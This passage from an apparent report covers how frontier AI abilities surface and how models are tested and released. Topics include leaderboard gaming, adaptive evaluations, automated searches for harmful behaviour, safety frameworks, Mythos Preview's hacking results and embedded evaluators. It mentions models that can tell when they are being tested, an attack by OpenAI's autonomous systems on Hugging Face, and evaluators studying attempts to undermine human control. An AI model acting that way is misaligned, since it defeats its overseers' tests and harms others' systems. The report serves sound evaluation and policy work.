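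The prompts are open-ended, but rare abilities barely change a rating, just as they barely change a benchmark average. Suppose two models are equally good except that one prompt in 10,000 requires an ability only the first model has. Winning all of those votes would raise its win rate from 50% to 50.005% and its rating by about 0.03 points. Voters may also fail to recognise the ability, since a visitor who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is correct.

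*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the site's rankings because a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck. New votes after release would correct that error.

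The study also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models to suit the site's voters, which makes a high rating weaker evidence of general skill. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Private testing could still help developers discover abilities, because they can see what thousands of people do with an unreleased model. The public learns of those abilities only if the developer discloses them.

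### Tests that adjust to the model

Questions that a language model almost always passes reveal little about its ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for questions that a model passes about half the time. The method uses the Rasch model from educational testing, which is the formula behind Epoch AI's index with the slope set to 1 for every question. If $p$ is the language model's chance of passing a question, one attempt gives $p(1-p)$ units of information about its ability. That is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as 25 questions at 99%.

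Each question combines an ordinary request with up to three complications, such as a word limit or a role-play. The search tries combinations on the model and gives each one a reward of $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The reward is 1 for a pass rate of 50% and 0.2 for a pass rate of 90%. The search then favours requests and complications that have earned high rewards. Nine open models attempt the resulting questions, 40 times each, to put the difficulties on a common scale.

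Wang and colleagues tried this on four skills: refusing harmful requests, accepting harmless ones that look suspicious, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when the user disagrees. They then tested five new models on all four. In 7 of the 20 cases, the new model fell outside the range of the original nine, so the existing questions could not place it precisely. Falcon-H1R-7B, for example, was far better at refusing harmful requests than any of the nine. A quick test with the existing questions put its ability at 4.91, but adding new questions from the search lowered the estimate to 3.12. On a question of difficulty 3, the first estimate implies a pass rate of 87% and the second 53%.

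This method measures how far a known ability extends. It can't reveal a new kind of ability, because people have already chosen the skills, the requests and the complications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer lists might uncover boundaries their search could not reach.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) leaves more of the choice to software. A language model divides a subject into abilities and writes tasks for each. The program then selects which abilities to test and estimates performance on the rest, which reduces the number of tests needed. For mathematics, this produced 78 abilities and more than 8,500 tasks. The search covers a subject more evenly than a person might, but someone still has to name the subject.

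### Newer automated searches

Comparing a model with its predecessor is one way to decide what counts as surprising. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that has at most ten turns to send the same prompts to two models, look for a consistent difference and test its guess on further prompts. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each pair.

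Most findings were minor. For example, Gemini 3 Pro put emojis into enthusiastic writing where Gemini 2.5 Pro used capital letters, and Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. One finding was a difference in ability. When a prompt asked for exactly 41 characters or exactly 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash hit the target every time in natural prose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed. The agent couldn't see the models' hidden reasoning, so it couldn't tell whether Gemini 3 Flash was counting as it went.

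Google DeepMind also checked the agent on cases with known answers. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models, and it often identified planted behaviours, such as answering in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. But it missed the main change in a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman, and reported other differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting. The team attributes this to the altered model, because the training had changed much more than intended. A new commercial model also differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the agent could miss an important new ability there too. It would not detect an ability that both models share.

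*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends Lu, Hu and Clune's search by changing the models as well as the tasks. Its program combines the weights of small open models to make new ones, while a larger model writes new tasks to suit their level. The program then picks a group of models that together solve as many of the tasks as possible. On standard benchmarks, groups of eight scored 10.2% higher on average than one larger model, but a question counted as solved if any of the eight got it right, so the group had eight tries and the larger model had one. Compared with eight tries by a single ordinary small model, the improvement was only 2.0%.

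The program also removes every task that none of its models can solve. This gets rid of broken tasks, but it would discard a task that a model could solve with a better prompt or more time. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

Other automated searches look for harmful behaviour. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the nonprofit Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. In open Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, the agents found previously unknown problems, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking prompts. Anthropic offers a tool, Petri, in which an agent holds many conversations with a model to explore a researcher's hypothesis about its behaviour. *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and results for newer frontier models.

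The Transluce agents and Petri start from a description of what to look for and can find prompts that bring it out. The same approach could narrow the elicitation gap for abilities, for example by finding that GPT-3 multiplies better inside a piece of fiction. It would do less for the coverage gap, because someone would first have to think of testing multiplication.

None of these projects reports finding an important ability before users did. Gemini 3 Flash's control of length comes closest, but it is a modest skill, and Google DeepMind does not say whether users had already noticed it. OpenAI's run of an unreleased model on about 4,000 maths problems is a stronger example of a developer finding results first, but the company already knew which ability it was looking for.

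## How should frontier models be tested and released if abilities surface later?

Developers can't count on finding a model's important abilities before users do, so they need rules for testing and release that work even when tests miss something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers similar topics. These documents deal mainly with a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

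### Strong tests and safety margins

A tester who uses a weak prompt or scaffold may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has one. The EU code therefore calls for companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to leave a safety margin below the level of risk they consider unacceptable. The margin allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level.

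Anthropic tried to put numbers on these requirements in the first version of its policy, from September 2023. It called for testers to use 1% of computing for elicitation, and for a sixfold buffer so that testers would be warned while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

Anthropic's (2026) running history of the policy reports that some tests in the first year lacked basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence anyway. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

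The sixfold margin may also have been too small. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, in one case, step-by-step reasoning improved performance as much as about nine times more training compute would, so a single new prompting method could have exceeded the margin.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 and instead asked testers to match the effort of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how later improvements would change the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, doesn't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it requires the company to publish its evidence and reasoning.

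This approach depends heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessment than it would like. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI policy institute, welcomes the greater openness but points out that the company still largely reports on itself.

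### Retesting and monitoring

A model that passed its tests in January may be more dangerous by June if people have found a better prompt or built a better scaffold. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. The EU code calls for companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic used to test every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to test less thoroughly, so it lengthened the interval to six months.

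Under the current schedule, Anthropic can still be slow to report on abilities that users discover. It has to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks of certain kinds. Neither rule applies when users find a new ability in an older model. A Risk Report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication. If users found a dangerous ability the day after that cut-off, a report covering it might not appear for about seven months. Anthropic could act much sooner, but the policy sets no deadline for this case.

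Monitoring can reveal a model's abilities earlier. Where a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar system in three stages: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

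Classifiers can only flag the kinds of use they were set up to detect. A classifier for weapons questions would not have revealed that Claude could name the author of an anonymous text. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined, which is demanding because a crowd can try far more prompts.

### Claude Mythos Preview before release

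In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. This is staged access, in which a developer lets a small group use a model before deciding whether to let in more people. Anthropic says in the system card, which describes its tests of the model, that it limited access because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The selected organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in their software, as part of a programme called Project Glasswing.

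Anthropic's tests showed that the model was very good at hacking but could no longer measure how good. Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, quotes the card's statement that the model was "saturating nearly all" of Anthropic's own tests and the outside ones the company knew of. In *Section 3*, a summary of the card's chapter on hacking, hugobowne adds that the model could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance.

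The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides an outside check. On the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because there were only ten attempts, its true rate of completing the attack could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

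The result may understate the model's ability, because the model was still getting further with more computing when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The result may also overstate the danger to real companies, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this second problem an "evaluation gap".

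The institute also reported that the model could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions a later result in which the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI explains that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the much stronger one that partners received. The earlier failure may have come from the early version. Test results from an unfinished model can therefore be out of date by the time the model is released.

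### What the June review found

Epoch AI's review, published in June, separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, for example by working out the exact input that lets the attacker run any program.

There was strong evidence of a jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large difference between the two models. Some people had thought they were equally good, partly because they were looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several other benchmarks.

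The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due only to a much better model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models.

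The software project curl is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. A startup, AISLE, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

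Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. That can still matter a lot in practice, since someone has to check every report. To measure how much better the model is at finding flaws, researchers would need to give old and new models the same code and budget.

### Outrunning the hacking tests

Other testers also ran into saturation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Armadin's co-founder considered those tests useless. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Armadin sells attack testing. But the AI Security Institute also expects that simulations without defences will no longer be enough to distinguish the best models,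 and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

The US government gave its agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, so the public may never see the results.

Then, in July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had missed it in two years of review. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

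Some hacking benchmarks include cryptography puzzles, but those puzzles have known solutions, so a high score is weak evidence about whether a model can break a method that nobody has broken. A high AIME score was similarly weak evidence about whether a model could solve open Erdős problems. The attack also took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. At that price per task, running Cybench's 40 tasks once would cost $4 million.

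The HAWK result supports staged access, since the developer found the attack itself and HAWK's designers could respond before anyone relied on it. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, seven weeks before it published the attack. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months of restricted use had taught Anthropic and its partners a lot about software flaws, which the partners were looking for, but they were less likely to learn about other abilities.

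### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model just before release can also be too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The paper adds that some models can tell when they are being tested, and that safety depends partly on a company's own procedures, which outsiders can't observe by prompting a model.

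In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first results three weeks later. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which suggests that the evaluators could publish conclusions uncomfortable for Anthropic.

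METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence shows.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, describe the terms of their agreements in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The other two are METR, which will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

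| Evaluator | Length of stay | What it examines | A limit on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | First results after three weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
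| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Talking to employees matters because they may know about a problem the evaluators haven't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

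Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but thinks the evaluators are well chosen and their work is valuable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests for access the company refused. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for flaws that outsiders could exploit, as long as it has a time limit.

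Most of this work concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. METR can run its own elicitation experiments at OpenAI, but it will use them to look for misbehaviour. Evaluators may still hear about abilities that employees have noticed but not announced, though they could also miss abilities that nobody at the company has noticed. If Transluce found a new ability in an internal model, its agreement would prevent it from telling the public.

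### Learning by release

Since *Our approach to AI safety* in 2023, OpenAI has argued that laboratory work can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so a developer has to learn from real use. It therefore favours releasing models to gradually larger groups of people.

This argument is strongest for abilities that only a rare prompt reveals, because the public tries far more prompts than any team of testers. Users in a restricted release try a number somewhere in between. If models improve in small steps, the public also meets each new danger in a milder form first, and can prepare for the next.

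Critics answer that the public then bears the risk of the test without having agreed to it. People who had written anonymously for years could not prepare for models that identify them, and a developer that later blocks such requests can't make an exposed writer anonymous again. If an ability could be used to kill many people, the risk of even one malicious user discovering it may be unacceptable.

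The objection is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Other people can also remove the safeguards or train the model further. Cognition made Kimi K3 a better coding agent through further training, and someone could make a model better at hacking the same way. A developer who publishes weights should therefore leave a larger safety margin than one who keeps them private.

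But publishing weights also lets outsiders check a model independently. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Epoch AI's review later supported part of Anthropic's account, but it had to rely largely on results from organisations with privileged access.

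Another objection is that most surprises are harmless, so wide margins delay useful products for little benefit. Users' discoveries in released models support the first part of this objection. Chess, unicorn drawings and proofs about primitive sets did no obvious harm, while the ability to work out where a photo was taken or who wrote a text threatens privacy. But these are the famous cases, and people who discover a way to do serious harm have good reason to keep quiet.

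There is also some evidence that caution has drawbacks. The person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. And when a developer withholds a model that is good at hacking, most of the people who defend computer systems can't use it either.

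Precautions can also turn out to be unnecessary. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Hong and colleagues later found that models from that period gave novices no significant help in a laboratory, although their trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. These safeguards block some legitimate questions, but releasing the model without them could have been far worse if it had needed them.

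That difference in stakes is a good argument for limiting wide margins to a few severe dangers, as the safety frameworks do. If a company had to rule out every unknown ability, it could never release anything. Limiting the requirement to specific dangers, such as serious help with biological weapons, at least lets the company know what to test for. The drawback is that a severe danger outside the listed categories gets no margin.

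Competition makes any safety margin harder to keep. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others with weaker safeguards continue, the world could end up less safe. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make such a case too. GovAI prefers this honesty to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.
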